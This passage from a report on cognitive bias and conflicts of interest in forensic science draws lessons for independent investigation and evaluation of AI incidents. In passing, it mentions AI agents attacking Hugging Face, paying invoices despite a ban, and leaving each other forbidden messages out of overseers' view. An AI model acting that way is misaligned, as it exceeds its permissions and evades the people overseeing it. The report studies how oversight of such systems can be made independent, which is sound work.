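All 17 worked in the same laboratory and followed the same guidelines, so their disagreement is good evidence that reading a mixture involves personal judgment. The evidence that the plea bargain swayed the original analysts is weaker, because the researchers did not test a comparison group that knew about it, and the original analysts may have differed from the 17 in other ways, such as their training. Dror and Hampikian acknowledge that it is hard to draw scientific conclusions from real casework. They also describe how John Butler of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology sent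 identical mixture data to many laboratories. The laboratories' statistics for the same profile ranged from about one in 430,000 to about one in a quadrillion. Given that much variation, the original analysts could have reached an unusual result without being influenced by the plea bargain.

If the plea bargain did influence the analysts, however, the attacker's testimony had in effect corroborated itself.

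### How a court can count a confession twice

A made-up case shows how much damage this can do. Suppose that before the court hears any evidence, the odds that the suspect left some marks at a crime scene are 1 to 100. He then confesses. Guilty people confess more often than innocent ones, and in this case the confession multiplies the odds by 20. The marks resemble his, and taken alone they multiply the odds by 10. If the confession and the marks are independent of each other, the court can combine them:

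1/100 × 20 × 10 = 2

The odds are now 2 to 1, which is a probability of about 67%. That leaves a great deal of doubt.

Now suppose the examiner hears about the confession before she looks at the marks. Some of the blurred ridges seem clearer to her than they otherwise would, and she reports that the marks multiply the odds by 50. The court has heard the confession too, and it does the same sum as before:

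1/100 × 20 × 50 = 10

The odds have risen to 10 to 1, a probability of about 91%, although there is no new evidence and nobody has lied. The extra factor of five comes from counting part of the confession's weight a second time, as fingerprint evidence.

The court needs to know what the marks add to the other evidence. Knowing about confessions may well make the examiner right more often about who left the marks, since most confessions contain real information, so the practice can seem harmless or even conscientious. But the court cannot correct her figure for the confession's influence, because nobody, including her, knows that she would have said 10 without it.

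The mistake is worst when the confession is false. If the judge throws it out, the marks alone should leave the odds at 1 to 10, a probability of about 9%. The examiner's inflated figure raises the odds to 1 to 2, or 33%, so the rejected confession still affects the verdict through her report.

The same thing can happen when a developer and an outside team both report on an AI incident. Suppose the developer tells the investigators that a badly built test environment caused the trouble, and this leads them to read ambiguous passages in the transcripts more charitably. Anyone who reads both reports will count the developer's explanation twice. OpenAI and the outside investigators had influenced each other's work, so the agreement between their August reports is weaker evidence than it seems. Their disagreement about the agents' motives is more informative, because the investigators resisted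 the explanation they had been hearing.

### The FBI and the Madrid fingerprint

On 11 March 2004, terrorists bombed commuter trains in Madrid. Spanish police found a fingerprint on a plastic bag and sent an image to the FBI, which searched databases holding the prints of more than 47 million people. One search produced a list of 20 candidates. Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon, was fourth on the list. His prints were on file from his military service and an arrest as a teenager. On 19 March an FBI examiner identified the print as Mayfield's. A second examiner verified the identification, and the head of their unit reviewed it and agreed.

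The FBI put Mayfield under surveillance and arrested him on 6 May. On 19 May the Spanish police announced that the print belonged to an Algerian, Ouhnane Daoud. Mayfield was released after 14 days in custody, and the FBI apologised to him. The fullest account of the mistake is *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006), by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General.

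The two men's fingerprints were unusually similar. The FBI examiner had charted 15 details that the print from the bag seemed to share with Mayfield's, and ten of them also fitted Daoud's. A search of such a large database tends to find close resemblances like this, because the computer returns the most similar prints whether or not the right person is on file. One fingerprint expert told the Inspector General that he had seen 25 to 30 false identifications in 14 years on a certification board, and that all but one had started with a computer search.

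The resemblance does not account for the other five details, which had no counterpart on Daoud's finger. They were blurred patches that the examiner had interpreted with Mayfield's print in front of him. The Inspector General could show this because the examiner had marked seven details for the computer search before he had seen anybody's prints for comparison. After he saw Mayfield's, he changed five of the seven, each time to make the fit better. His original reading had been correct in four of those five cases. The FBI did not require examiners to write down what they saw before making a comparison, so without the computer search there would have been no record of his first impressions.

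The Inspector General called this circular reasoning. It differs from the bias in the experiments because the examiner needed the information that misled him, since he had to see both prints to compare them. The problem was the order in which he examined the prints, which sequential unmasking tries to solve.

#### Why the checks failed

Soon after the error was discovered, the FBI invited seven fingerprint experts to review it. They concluded that the two later examinations were "tainted" because the examiners already knew that a colleague had found a match. The unit chief partly confirmed this. He told the Inspector General that his high regard for his two colleagues had biased his review, and that he had looked over their results without doing a complete examination.

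The Inspector General was more cautious about the second examiner, who had carried out the formal verification, and did not find enough evidence that the FBI's procedure had caused his mistake. The examiner declined an interview and had left no notes of his reasoning. Witnesses described him as thorough and hard to influence. A fourth expert, Kenneth Moses, had no FBI career to protect. The court appointed him to examine the print independently, and he also concluded that it was Mayfield's.

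Moses' mistake is evidence against the idea that the verifier was afraid to contradict a colleague. It is much weaker evidence against contextual bias, because Moses also knew the FBI's conclusion. In a talk about the case, he described the point when "my mind shifted toward agreement with the Bureau's identification". He may have been misled by the ten shared details, by the FBI's reputation or by both. A blind verification, in which the second examiner does not know the first result, would have helped to separate these explanations, although a blind verifier might have made the same mistake because of the resemblance.

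Apart from this case, the Inspector General found reason to doubt that verification was catching many errors. The unit had made thousands of identifications since 2001, yet its chief had never had to settle a disagreement between an examiner and a verifier. The examiners may have been extremely careful, or the verifiers may seldom have looked for reasons to disagree.

#### The warning from Spain

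On 13 April the Spanish police reported that their own comparison with Mayfield's prints was negative. The FBI laboratory did not find out why. Two days later it said it was "absolutely confident" of the match. By then its examiners had learned that Mayfield was a Muslim and a lawyer who had represented a convicted terrorist. The Inspector General found that they had not known his religion when they made the identification, so his religion cannot explain the original mistake. But the unit chief admitted that if the suspect had been someone like the "Maytag Repairman", a harmless character from American television advertisements, the laboratory might have been more sceptical and caught the error.

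In the Inspector General's view, the laboratory did not reconsider mainly because the prints looked alike and it trusted its own experts, though what the examiners had learned about Mayfield probably contributed. That information could not make the print fit him any better, but it made a mistake seem less likely, so there seemed less reason to look for one. An AI investigator who hears early that an incident was a one-off may be just as slow to pursue a detail that does not fit.

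The FBI at first wrongly told the public that it had been working from a poor image, an explanation that embarrassed no one in the laboratory. It stopped using this explanation within days, and the seven outside experts agreed that the image was good enough. Their review was similar in some ways to the first visit to OpenAI. They met for two days at the FBI's laboratory, interviewed three members of staff and could not take the documents away. The FBI also presented many facts to them as settled before anyone had investigated those facts in detail. The Inspector General had much more material, more witnesses and more time, and considered these the main reasons the two inquiries reached different conclusions.

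### How good the evidence is

Cooper and Meterko's *Cognitive bias research in forensic science*, a systematic review first published in 2019, covers 29 studies, eleven of them on fingerprints, across 14 forensic disciplines. In 17 studies, all the participants were working examiners. Information about the suspect or the crime affected conclusions in nine of the eleven studies that tested it. The way examiners used comparison samples affected conclusions in all four studies that tested it, as did knowledge of an earlier examiner's decision in another four. These last two well-supported sources of bias were both present in the Mayfield case, along with the better-known one, information about the suspect.

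These counts do not measure how large the effects were, and a study that finds bias is probably easier to publish than one that finds none. The reviewers also work for the Innocence Project, an American organisation that tries to free wrongly convicted people and so has a stake in the subject. Their affiliation is relevant in a report about independence, but it is no reason to reject their count, which anyone can check against the studies.

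Two of the eleven studies on case information found no effect, and the effects found in other studies were not always in the expected direction. In a 2009 experiment, fingerprint specialists received extra information while verifying someone else's conclusion. The information influenced them less than it influenced novices, and it made them more reluctant to commit to a conclusion. Training may therefore offer some protection, and some examiners seem to become more careful when they receive suspicious information.

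Critics can also object that many of the experiments are artificial. An examiner who knows she is in a study may concentrate harder than she does in ordinary casework, or care less because nobody will go to prison. In 2006 Dror addressed this by testing people at work without their knowledge. But he had to find experts who had given their consent, whose old cases the researchers could obtain in secret, and who did not know what the real Madrid print looked like. Very few people qualified. Experiments on this subject tend to be either large or realistic, but not both, so the case for contextual bias depends on the results of the two kinds agreeing, which they mostly do.

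These studies give good reason to believe that context can change an expert's mind when the evidence is ambiguous, but they are a poor guide to how often this happens in ordinary casework, where many comparisons are easy. *A risk-based approach to cognitive bias in forensic science* (2019) argues that laboratories should weigh the danger against the cost before they adopt expensive countermeasures. This is sensible advice for a laboratory with thousands of clear prints to examine. The case for countermeasures seems stronger in a major AI incident, because there are few such inquiries, the findings can affect everyone who uses the model, and much of the evidence is written reasoning that two careful readers could interpret differently.

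### When the context may be relevant

The most heated argument about this research concerns a 2021 study by Dror and several co-authors, some of them forensic pathologists. Forensic pathologists are doctors who examine bodies and decide, among other things, whether a death was an accident or a homicide. The researchers sent 133 pathologists an account of a child's death. The medical findings were always the same, but some pathologists read that the child was Black and in the care of the mother's boyfriend, and others that the child was white and in the care of a grandmother.

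Of the 133 pathologists, 78 replied that they did not have enough information to choose. Among the rest, those who had read about the white child and the grandmother chose accident twice as often as homicide, while those who had read about the Black child and the boyfriend chose homicide five times as often as accident. The researchers also examined death certificates from Nevada and found that pathologists there recorded homicide more often when the dead child was Black.

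According to *The Bias Hunter* in Science, the study "set off a firestorm" among forensic scientists. Gill, Pinneri and colleagues (2021), all from the National Association of Medical Examiners, responded with a letter in the journal that published the study. The New Republic described a continuing feud within the profession.

The experiment's serious weakness is that it changed the child's race and the caregiver at the same time, so it cannot show which of them affected the pathologists. Nobody would defend using race to decide how a child died, but a pathologist could argue that the caregiver is a legitimate part of the circumstances. If boyfriends harm children more often than grandmothers do, knowing who the caregiver was provides some information about what happened. The death certificates do not settle the matter, since they cannot show how much of the difference came from how the pathologists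 judged the deaths and how much from how the children actually died.

The calculation above provides a good reply to the argument about caregivers. A jury will hear who was looking after the child. If the pathologist has already factored that into a finding that sounds purely medical, the jury will count it twice, even if it is relevant to guilt. The pathologist could avoid this by stating what the body shows and, separately, what the circumstances add.

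In a submission to the National Academies, Dror wrote that pathologists "require context to do their job", and he put digital forensics in the same category. He wants to know which context they should use, how they should use it and how much it affected the conclusion.

AI investigation is closer to digital forensics than to fingerprint comparison. In the invoice case from the beginning of this report, an investigator could not recognise the incident without knowing that the agent was forbidden to make payments. She also needs to know what tools it had and what it was asked to do, but not that the developer plans to release a new model next month. Other facts are harder to classify because their relevance depends on the question she is trying to answer. If the developer tells her that the same model has behaved well in a million other runs, that is relevant to how often the fault occurs,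 but not to whether the agent understood the ban when it paid the invoices.

### Why examiners do not correct for it themselves

People are bad at noticing when a confession has influenced them, which makes it hard for them to allow for it. In 2017 Jeff Kukucka and colleagues published a survey of 403 forensic examiners in 21 countries. Many of them accepted that bias affected other examiners but did not think it affected their own work, a pattern psychologists call the bias blind spot. Many also believed they could overcome bias by trying to ignore it. The five experts in the Madrid experiment had clear instructions to do that, but four of them still changed their decisions.

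The survey measured what examiners believe, not how biased they are, so it cannot show that any particular examiner was wrong about herself. But it makes an investigator's assurance that she kept an open mind less useful, because a biased examiner would sincerely say the same.

AI analysts that read the transcripts can have the same difficulty. In Anthropic's experiments, copies of Mythos 5 judged the evidence better when they were not shown the history that had led up to it. An AI analyst whose instructions begin with the developer's explanation of an incident may similarly have trouble judging the evidence that follows.

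## How payment and command shape findings

An expert may favor the side that hired her, even if it never asks for a particular answer. Forensic psychologists call this adversarial allegiance. It matters for AI because developers have so far chosen who may investigate their agents, and some also pay the people who evaluate their models.

### The same files for two sides

American courts sometimes have to decide whether a sex offender is likely to offend again. Each side can bring its own expert, and studies of real cases found that opposing experts tended to score the same offender in favor of the side that had hired them. Those studies could not show why. A prosecutor who wants a high score may look for an expert who always gives high scores.

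In 2013 the psychologists Daniel Murrie and Marcus Boccaccini and their colleagues published an experiment that took this choice away from the lawyers. They paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to review the same offenders' files, and deceived some into believing they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. Those who believed they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores. The largest gap between the two groups was 0.85 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores are spread). If the scores follow a bell curve, a gap of that size means that a typical prosecution expert would rate the offender as more dangerous than about 80% of the defence experts would.

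The experts used two scales. The Psychopathy Checklist requires much judgment, for example about whether an offender feels remorse. The Static-99R mostly scores facts from his record, such as his age and earlier convictions. Allegiance affected scores on the checklist more. An AI investigation includes both kinds of work. Counting the agents that attacked Hugging Face is like scoring the Static-99R, while deciding whether an agent understood that it was doing wrong is more like using the checklist. An investigator who leaned towards the developer might get all the numbers right and still be too generous about the agents' motives.

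The experiment compared the two sides only with each other, so it cannot show which was closer to the truth. Allegiance did not affect every expert, but in the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*, Murrie says the team was surprised "by how easy it was to find" the effect. When the researchers later sent the participants their scores, many still thought allegiance was a risk for people in a different kind of job, according to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*. Allegiance may also be more likely when the evidence has flaws. Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance May Be More Likely When Evidence Is Flawed* suggests that defence experts judge flawed evidence more harshly than prosecution experts, partly because they look for support for the view they started with.

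Psychologists disagree about what causes allegiance. Stanley Brodsky attributes it to loyalty towards one's own group, while Tess Neal and Tom Grisso stress the habit of looking for evidence that confirms one's expectations. Others suspect that experts want the money. Murrie and Boccaccini think all of these may contribute, depending on the person. Changing who pays investigators would help reduce the influence of money, but it would do much less about their loyalty to people they work beside every day.

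Outside an experiment, clients also choose their experts, which adds to the problem. Suppose that equally honest experts' opinions of how serious an incident was follow a bell curve, and that the developer knows roughly where each expert stands. If it hires the most lenient of three candidates, it will on average get an opinion 0.85 standard deviations milder than the typical expert's. This is as large as the biggest effect in the experiment, even though the developer has not changed anyone's mind. With ten candidates, the difference grows to about 1.5 standard deviations.

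### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested what happens when the client can no longer choose or pay the expert. Since 1996, heavily polluting factories there have had to hire a certified auditor, who measures their pollution three times a year and reports to the state regulator. Like AI investigators, these auditors are under pressure from clients who want to hear that nothing is wrong. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) report in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that a factory could buy an audit for as little as 10,000 rupees, then about $200. They estimated that an audit of a textile factory, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees to carry out, so some auditors were evidently selling readings they had never taken.

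The researchers worked with the regulator and included all 473 eligible factories in two industrial regions. For about half of them, chosen at random, they changed four things:

1. They assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept the choice.
2. They paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, which covered the cost of doing the work properly.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
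4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the repeated ones. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at factories that had stayed under the old system, without warning the auditors. Under that system, auditors had reported that 93% of factories met the limit for particulates, the dust and soot in smoke. The colleges found 59% of them above it. The auditors' readings also clustered just under the limit, where they would look acceptable without attracting attention:

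| Factories | Auditors' particulate readings just under the limit | Repeated readings just under the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings under the old system falsely showed a factory within the limit. The new system cut such false reports by about 80% but, as the table shows, did not eliminate dishonest readings.

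Average pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations. The improvement came mostly from the dirtiest factories, which faced the greatest risk of action by the regulator once it received accurate reports, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. A few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group also increased this estimate. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, it fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

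In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. These firms reported more pollution at the factories that had not hired them, so the researchers could rule out that the new system had merely attracted more honest auditors. This strongly supports judging an investigation by the terms investigators work under as well as by their character.

#### Which change did the work

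The experiment cannot show which of the four changes mattered most, because every factory in the new system got all four. Duflo and colleagues had too few factories to test each change separately, and they thought some changes would fail on their own. If a central pool paid the auditors but factories still chose them, factories would keep looking for lenient ones. Repeated readings would do little if auditors still needed a reputation for leniency to be rehired. An auditor assigned at random but paid less than the cost of the tests would be tempted to invent the results.

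Two comparisons suggest that checking and rewarding accuracy produced a substantial part of the new system's effect, though neither was randomised. When the accuracy bonus began, the pollution that auditors reported in the new system rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old one. Audit firms that had recently had their work repeated also became more accurate at factories still under the old system, presumably because they realised they might be checked there too.

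This would be inconvenient for AI, because a central fund is much easier to copy than the checks. An engineer can measure the same chimney again with the same kind of instrument, but no instrument measures why an agent ignored a ban. Investigators could repeat some of each other's work, such as counting the agents involved, but rewarding them with a bonus for identifying the right root cause would require someone to know it already.

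The central pool also held money that the researchers had raised for the study. The factories did not pay into it, and the people who ran it had no reason to please them. The experiment is therefore good evidence for taking the choice of auditor away from the client, but it shows very little about what happens to a permanent fund when the companies under investigation pay into it.

### Crime laboratories paid by conviction

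Some American crime laboratories have had a financial interest in convictions. Roger Koppl and Meghan Sacks pointed out in *The Criminal Justice System Creates Incentives for False Convictions* (2013) that many public laboratories receive part of their funding per conviction. At least 17 states have funded laboratories this way. Tennessee collected more than $22 million over eleven years from drunk-driving convictions alone.

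Koppl and Sacks describe the result as what economists call a multitask problem. When someone has two tasks but gets rewarded for only one, they tend to neglect the other. A laboratory should help convict the guilty and clear the innocent, but a conviction fee rewards only the first. Police and prosecutors likewise have much more incentive to win convictions than to make sure they have the right person.

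This argument is mainly about incentives and does not establish how many wrongful convictions the fees caused. A salaried examiner does not receive the fee, and one test makes little difference to a laboratory's budget. The effect on any single case is probably small, and much harder to demonstrate than the false readings in Gujarat. But tying the fee to the verdict has no offsetting benefit, since the state could give the laboratory the same amount whatever the verdict.

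The AI equivalent of the conviction fee would be paying an investigator only if the findings favored the model. Apollo Research, which tests models for developers, refuses work on such terms. Paying investigators for each fault they find would create the opposite incentive, as would letting a public fund keep the fines it helps to impose. Both would resemble the conviction fee even more closely, because the money would depend on a finding of guilt, though they might appeal to people who distrust the companies.

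### What AI investigators depend on

METR gets most of its funding from donations by foundations and individuals. It takes no funding from AI companies and rejects donations made by employees of the leading developers or at their direction. It also has a small contract to advise the European AI Office. Donors who support research on catastrophic risks from AI may have opinions of their own, and are unlikely to hope for a report that finds little of concern. But they don't own the models under investigation, and METR has enough donors that it could probably afford to publish findings one of them dislikes.

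Apollo Research has a very different policy. It generally asks the organisations it works for to pay a fair market price, but it does not accept miscellaneous grants or investments from them. It reasons that evaluation should become a normal profession in which people get paid for their work. This approach has some merit because a fixed fee, unlike a favour, has a definite size and a contract that outsiders could inspect. But METR's policy protects better against allegiance, because an evaluator that depends on fees has to keep attracting clients.

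METR accepts what it calls "significant free tokens" from the companies. Most of this dependence would be easy to end by paying for the tokens. At the rate of the Hugging Face inquiry, eight weeks of computing would cost about $3.7 million, which METR or a public fund could plausibly afford. But only the developer can lift its usage limits or switch off its filters, however much the investigator pays.

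Investigators' need to be invited back is harder to remove. An audit firm in Gujarat that lost one factory could look for another, but only a handful of companies train the most advanced models. A group that annoyed several of them would have little left to investigate, however much money it had. METR refuses company money, but that doesn't remove the need for future invitations, as the Hugging Face investigators' worries about access showed.

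Command can also be separate from payment. OpenAI set the terms of the Hugging Face inquiry without paying a fee. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates financial firms, can appoint an outside expert to review a firm at the firm's expense. In the invoice case, the developer could fund the whole investigation without much harm if a public body chose the investigator and told her to examine the training as well as the password.

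### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to embed independent evaluators in their companies and give them access similar to an employee's. These evaluators would mostly examine models and safety practices before anything went wrong, but they would also be present when something did. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) names the consulting company Accenture as an early partner. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work, which includes testing models and their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this kind of evaluation.

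The main advantage of embedding evaluators is that they can watch a model during training, follow the decisions about its release and talk to staff without arranging a visit. At OpenAI, such an evaluator might have learned in May of the agents' message boards. An evaluator who knows the company's systems also knows which records to ask for.

The disadvantage of giving an investigator a desk in the developer's office is that she becomes a colleague. If allegiance comes from group loyalty, this arrangement is likely to produce it. Duflo and colleagues cite psychologists who argued that auditors cannot remain impartial when they are deeply involved in a client's interests. The Gujarat results suggest that better incentives can change what auditors report, but those auditors spent only about three days a year at each factory.

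An embedded evaluator may also have a stake in a later investigation. If agents had been leaving each other forbidden messages for two months while she worked nearby, investigators would have to ask why she had not reported them. She would be a valuable witness, but someone else should lead the investigation.

#### Why Accenture is an awkward choice

Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic pays Accenture, while acknowledging that money from a pool or a government would be better. In its announcement, Anthropic also noted that there was no settled system for funding independent evaluation and no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. It deserves credit for saying so. A company that wanted evaluators right away had to pay them or find some who would work for free.

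The fee may be a smaller problem than Accenture's sales of Anthropic's products. Accenture has many other clients and could do without Anthropic's money more easily than a small evaluator could. But in December 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced a joint business group with Accenture and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude. A finding that Claude was unsafe could make it harder for those staff to sell projects built on it. Accenture would still have this interest in the result if somebody else paid for the evaluation.

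Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) states that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture might be large enough to pass a test of dependence, but a commercial partnership creates much the same conflict as a shareholding. After the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act barred auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audited. A similar rule for AI would bar an evaluator's parent company from building a business on the model under evaluation.

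Anthropic has also started to give a METR team employee-like access, and METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and is in early discussions with several organisations, including Hugging Face. The METR arrangement could produce useful evidence about allegiance if METR and Accenture answered the same questions about the same model, and each recorded its answers before seeing the other's. Outsiders could then compare Accenture, which Anthropic pays, with METR, which it does not. This comparison would be much weaker than Murrie's experiment because the two organisations differ in many other ways. But if Accenture were consistently milder on questions of judgment and the two agreed on simple facts, the pattern would resemble the one Murrie found.

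### A common fund with assigned investigators

In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) argue that companies should pay for evaluations without choosing the evaluator. They compare the present market with credit rating before the 2008 financial crisis, when a bank that did not get a top rating from one agency could go to another. They also warn that embedding evaluators on the developers' terms makes independent evaluation depend on the goodwill of a few companies.

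In their scheme, the law would require AI companies to pay into a common fund on a sliding scale. Neither companies nor evaluators would help to govern the fund's administrator, and a committee with fixed terms would oversee the assignments. Evaluators would submit plans, and the administrator would compare prices only among the technically adequate ones. A company could object that an evaluator had a documented conflict or lacked a qualification, but could not select a friendlier one. The administrator would pay evaluators as they completed agreed stages, without seeing their findings. Nobody would earn more for a favourable result or for discovering more failures.

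The scheme mostly concerns planned evaluations, but it also sets aside money for responding to incidents and repeating earlier tests. Neither the companies nor the original evaluators could veto the use of this money. Denying the evaluators a veto is a good idea, because an evaluator that approved a model has little reason to welcome an inquiry into what the model did later.

Kalkar and colleagues belong to organisations concerned with AI evaluation, a field that would gain from such a fund, so their proposal needs the same scrutiny as anyone else's. Cost is not a serious objection. Ten eight-week inquiries a year would need about $37 million for computing if each used it at the Hugging Face team's rate. Salaries would add to this, but Anthropic's planned investment with Accenture averages at least $200 million a year.

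#### Too few investigators

Random assignment worked in Gujarat partly because dozens of certified audit firms offered to do more audits than the experiment needed. Very few groups could investigate something like the Hugging Face attack, and most of them already work with the developers. Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet set up institutions to certify AI evaluators. If only two teams are qualified and one has recently advised the developer, the administrator has no real choice.

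Assignment would still help even if the developer got the same investigators it would have invited, because it could not threaten to replace them next time. The fund could also pay people to train, and Kalkar and colleagues would reserve some of its money for new entrants. For the first few years, though, a rule barring everyone with a past connection to a developer would probably exclude most people who understood its systems.

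Competitive bidding is also too slow for incident investigations, because evidence disappears while a committee compares plans. The Hugging Face investigators started work on the day of their agreement. A public fund should be able to start as quickly, which would require approved teams on permanent call and an order of assignment settled before the incident.

#### Investigators who used to work for developers, or hope to

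People with the right skills move between evaluators and developers, so an investigator paid from a common fund may still have worked for a developer last year or hope to work for one next. Kalkar and colleagues would exclude people from evaluating a company if they or their immediate family hold shares in it, and would stop evaluators from selling advice to a company they evaluate. Those rules cover existing financial ties, but not an investigator's wish to impress a future employer.

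Financial auditing offers a partial model. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, an audit firm cannot audit a company if the company's chief executive or finance chief worked on its audit for that firm during the previous year. A similar waiting period could apply to AI investigators who want to join a developer they have investigated. It should probably cover only that developer, because an industry-wide ban would discourage people from becoming investigators. Investigators who used to work for a developer should also stay off inquiries into it for a while, although they could still explain its systems to the team.

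Better pay would help retain good investigators, but it may not keep them honest. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires, where higher wages reduced corruption only when the chance of an audit was reasonably high. An AI fund that paid investigators well but never had a second team repeat their work would be relying on pay, the weaker of the two safeguards.

#### Who might capture the fund

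When a few companies provide most of a fund's money, they have a strong reason to influence its budget. They could keep the fund too poor to conduct a thorough investigation without ever interfering in one. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about what users may post, shows part of the problem. Meta put an initial $130 million into a trust that it cannot revoke, and separate trustees protect board members from dismissal. But the board relies on Meta to add money when the trust runs low.

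A compulsory levy is safer than a voluntary one because a company cannot respond to an unwelcome report by withholding its next payment. United States law already requires companies to fund the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises financial auditors. The Securities and Exchange Commission oversees the board's budget. Kalkar and colleagues propose that a public body approve the AI fund's budget and fees, and that the fund's accounts be independently audited each year.

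That protects the fund from the companies but makes it more vulnerable to politicians. A government that wanted its country's AI companies to look good could cut the levy or appoint a timid administrator. Such an appointment could do more damage than a developer's influence over one inquiry, because the administrator would choose the investigators for every inquiry. Making the fund the only source of money for investigations would therefore be unwise. Groups such as METR could continue to rely on donations and publish their own interpretations of the same evidence, if they were given access to it.

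## Crime laboratories outside police control, and the bodies that investigate them

A common fund changes who pays an investigator. A more drastic reform removes the whole laboratory from the control of the organisation that wants a particular answer. Several American cities and states have tried versions of this, while England has moved in the opposite direction.

These case histories are not controlled comparisons. The researchers in Gujarat picked factories at random, but nobody picked laboratories for separation that way. Most separations followed a scandal, which also brought new managers, more money and closer attention from journalists, and any of these could explain a later improvement. The histories are more useful for showing how a separated laboratory can still go wrong.

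### The 2009 recommendation and the states that went halfway

The National Academies' plan for separating laboratories from police and prosecutors depended on a new federal agency, the National Institute of Forensic Science, which would have distributed the funding for it. The committee that wrote the plan rejected placing this agency inside the Justice Department, whose main job is to enforce the law. The committee worried about haste as well as bias, because forensic scientists answering a detective's question sometimes feel pressure to cut corners.

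Congress never created the institute, so the money never arrived. In 2013 the Justice Department and the National Institute of Standards and Technology set up an advisory commission instead, but the department let it lapse in 2017. States and cities could still separate their laboratories from the police, but they had to raise the money and win the votes themselves. In 2025, Lab Manager's *What Is Forensic Independence and Why It Matters in Criminal Justice* described separation as still under way, with pilot schemes and hybrid arrangements.

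The recommendation's stated aim was "independence from or autonomy within the law enforcement community". This wording allowed hybrids, in which a laboratory claims autonomy while staying inside a law enforcement agency. Wisconsin did this in 2019, when it gave its laboratory its own division within the state's Department of Justice.

North Dakota took a similar step in 2003 with a law that required the state laboratory to be administratively separate from the bureau of criminal investigation, although both belonged to the attorney general's office. The North Dakota Senate's *2023 Senate Standing Committee Minutes* (2023) cover a bill that would have deleted this requirement. The attorney general and associations of police chiefs and sheriffs supported the bill, while a retired director of the laboratory and groups that help victims of abuse opposed it. Keith Findley, a law professor who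 heads a nonprofit concerned with forensic science, told the committee that giving police authority over scientists could not speed up testing unless the police meant to dictate how the scientists worked. He recommended hiring more staff. The committee replaced the bill with $388,000 for one new post and running costs, but a second committee voted against that funding. The laboratory stayed separate and got no extra staff from the bill.

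North Carolina's reform began with the case of Greg Taylor, who spent nearly 17 years in custody after being wrongly convicted of murder. A panel of judges freed him in 2010. The jury had heard that a stain on his truck gave chemical indications of blood. The State Bureau of Investigation's laboratory had also run a more specific test, which was negative, but it left that result out of its formal report. The attorney general asked two former FBI officials to look for similar cases, and they found about 230 in which the laboratory had omitted or misdescribed such results.

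A 2011 law made the laboratory a separate entity and gave it an advisory board and an ombudsperson. The bureau later moved to another department, but the laboratory stayed with the attorney general, whose lawyers defend convictions on appeal. *Report of the State Crime Lab Ombudsperson* (Brooks, 2024) praised the laboratory's technical work but noted that examiners still always knew when they were taking a proficiency test, and that outsiders needed a court order to see the records of an examiner's errors in particular cases. As ombudsperson, Brooks can recommend changes, but the laboratory's director and the attorney general decide whether to make them.

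### Houston's separate laboratory

In November 2002 the Houston television station KHOU reported that the police laboratory's DNA work was unreliable. State auditors found serious problems, and the police closed the DNA section. A new test soon excluded Josiah Sutton, who had spent more than four years in prison for a rape that the section had linked him to.

In 2005 Houston hired Michael Bromwich, who had investigated the FBI laboratory in the 1990s as the Justice Department's Inspector General. His team spent two years there and reviewed about 3,500 cases. The city paid more than $5 million for the inquiry, but a committee drawn largely from outside the police oversaw it, and Bromwich published reports as the work progressed.

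His final report, in 2007, blamed bad management, poor quality control, and years of neglect by the police department and the city. The DNA section had gone without a proper supervisor for years, and the roof leaked onto stored evidence. A police laboratory can be neglected like this even if no detective ever demands a match, because the police chief has one budget to divide and voters notice patrol cars more than a laboratory roof. An AI developer's internal investigators may face the same problem when they compete for staff and computing power with the team building the next model.

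In 2012 the city created a separate public corporation, now called the Houston Forensic Science Center, which took over the work in April 2014. The mayor nominates its directors and the city council confirms them. The directors meet in public and choose the person who runs the laboratory. The centre gets most of its money from the city, but it doesn't have to ask a police chief for it. It has become known for its blind testing programme, although a police laboratory could run one too.

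Separation does not explain the whole recovery, because most of the laboratory's sections gained accreditation in 2005, while they still belonged to the police. But in 2008 the police suspended DNA testing again after irregularities in the staff's proficiency tests.

### Washington's laboratory and its prosecutors

Washington, DC, separated its laboratory from the police earlier than Houston did, with much worse results. WTOP's *Long before latest DC crime lab troubles, some employees raised concerns* (2021) explains that a 2011 law made the Department of Forensic Sciences an independent city agency and required it to stay accredited, but the department lost its accreditation ten years later.

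The dispute began when the laboratory's examiners linked cartridge cases from two 2015 killings to a single weapon and experts hired by prosecutors disagreed. In April 2020 the federal prosecutors and the city's attorney general decided to have three outside experts audit the firearms unit. They invited the laboratory to take part, but it refused, according to testimony from the DC Office of the Attorney General. Jenifer Smith, the laboratory's director, suggested that her examiners were more cautious than prosecutors preferred.

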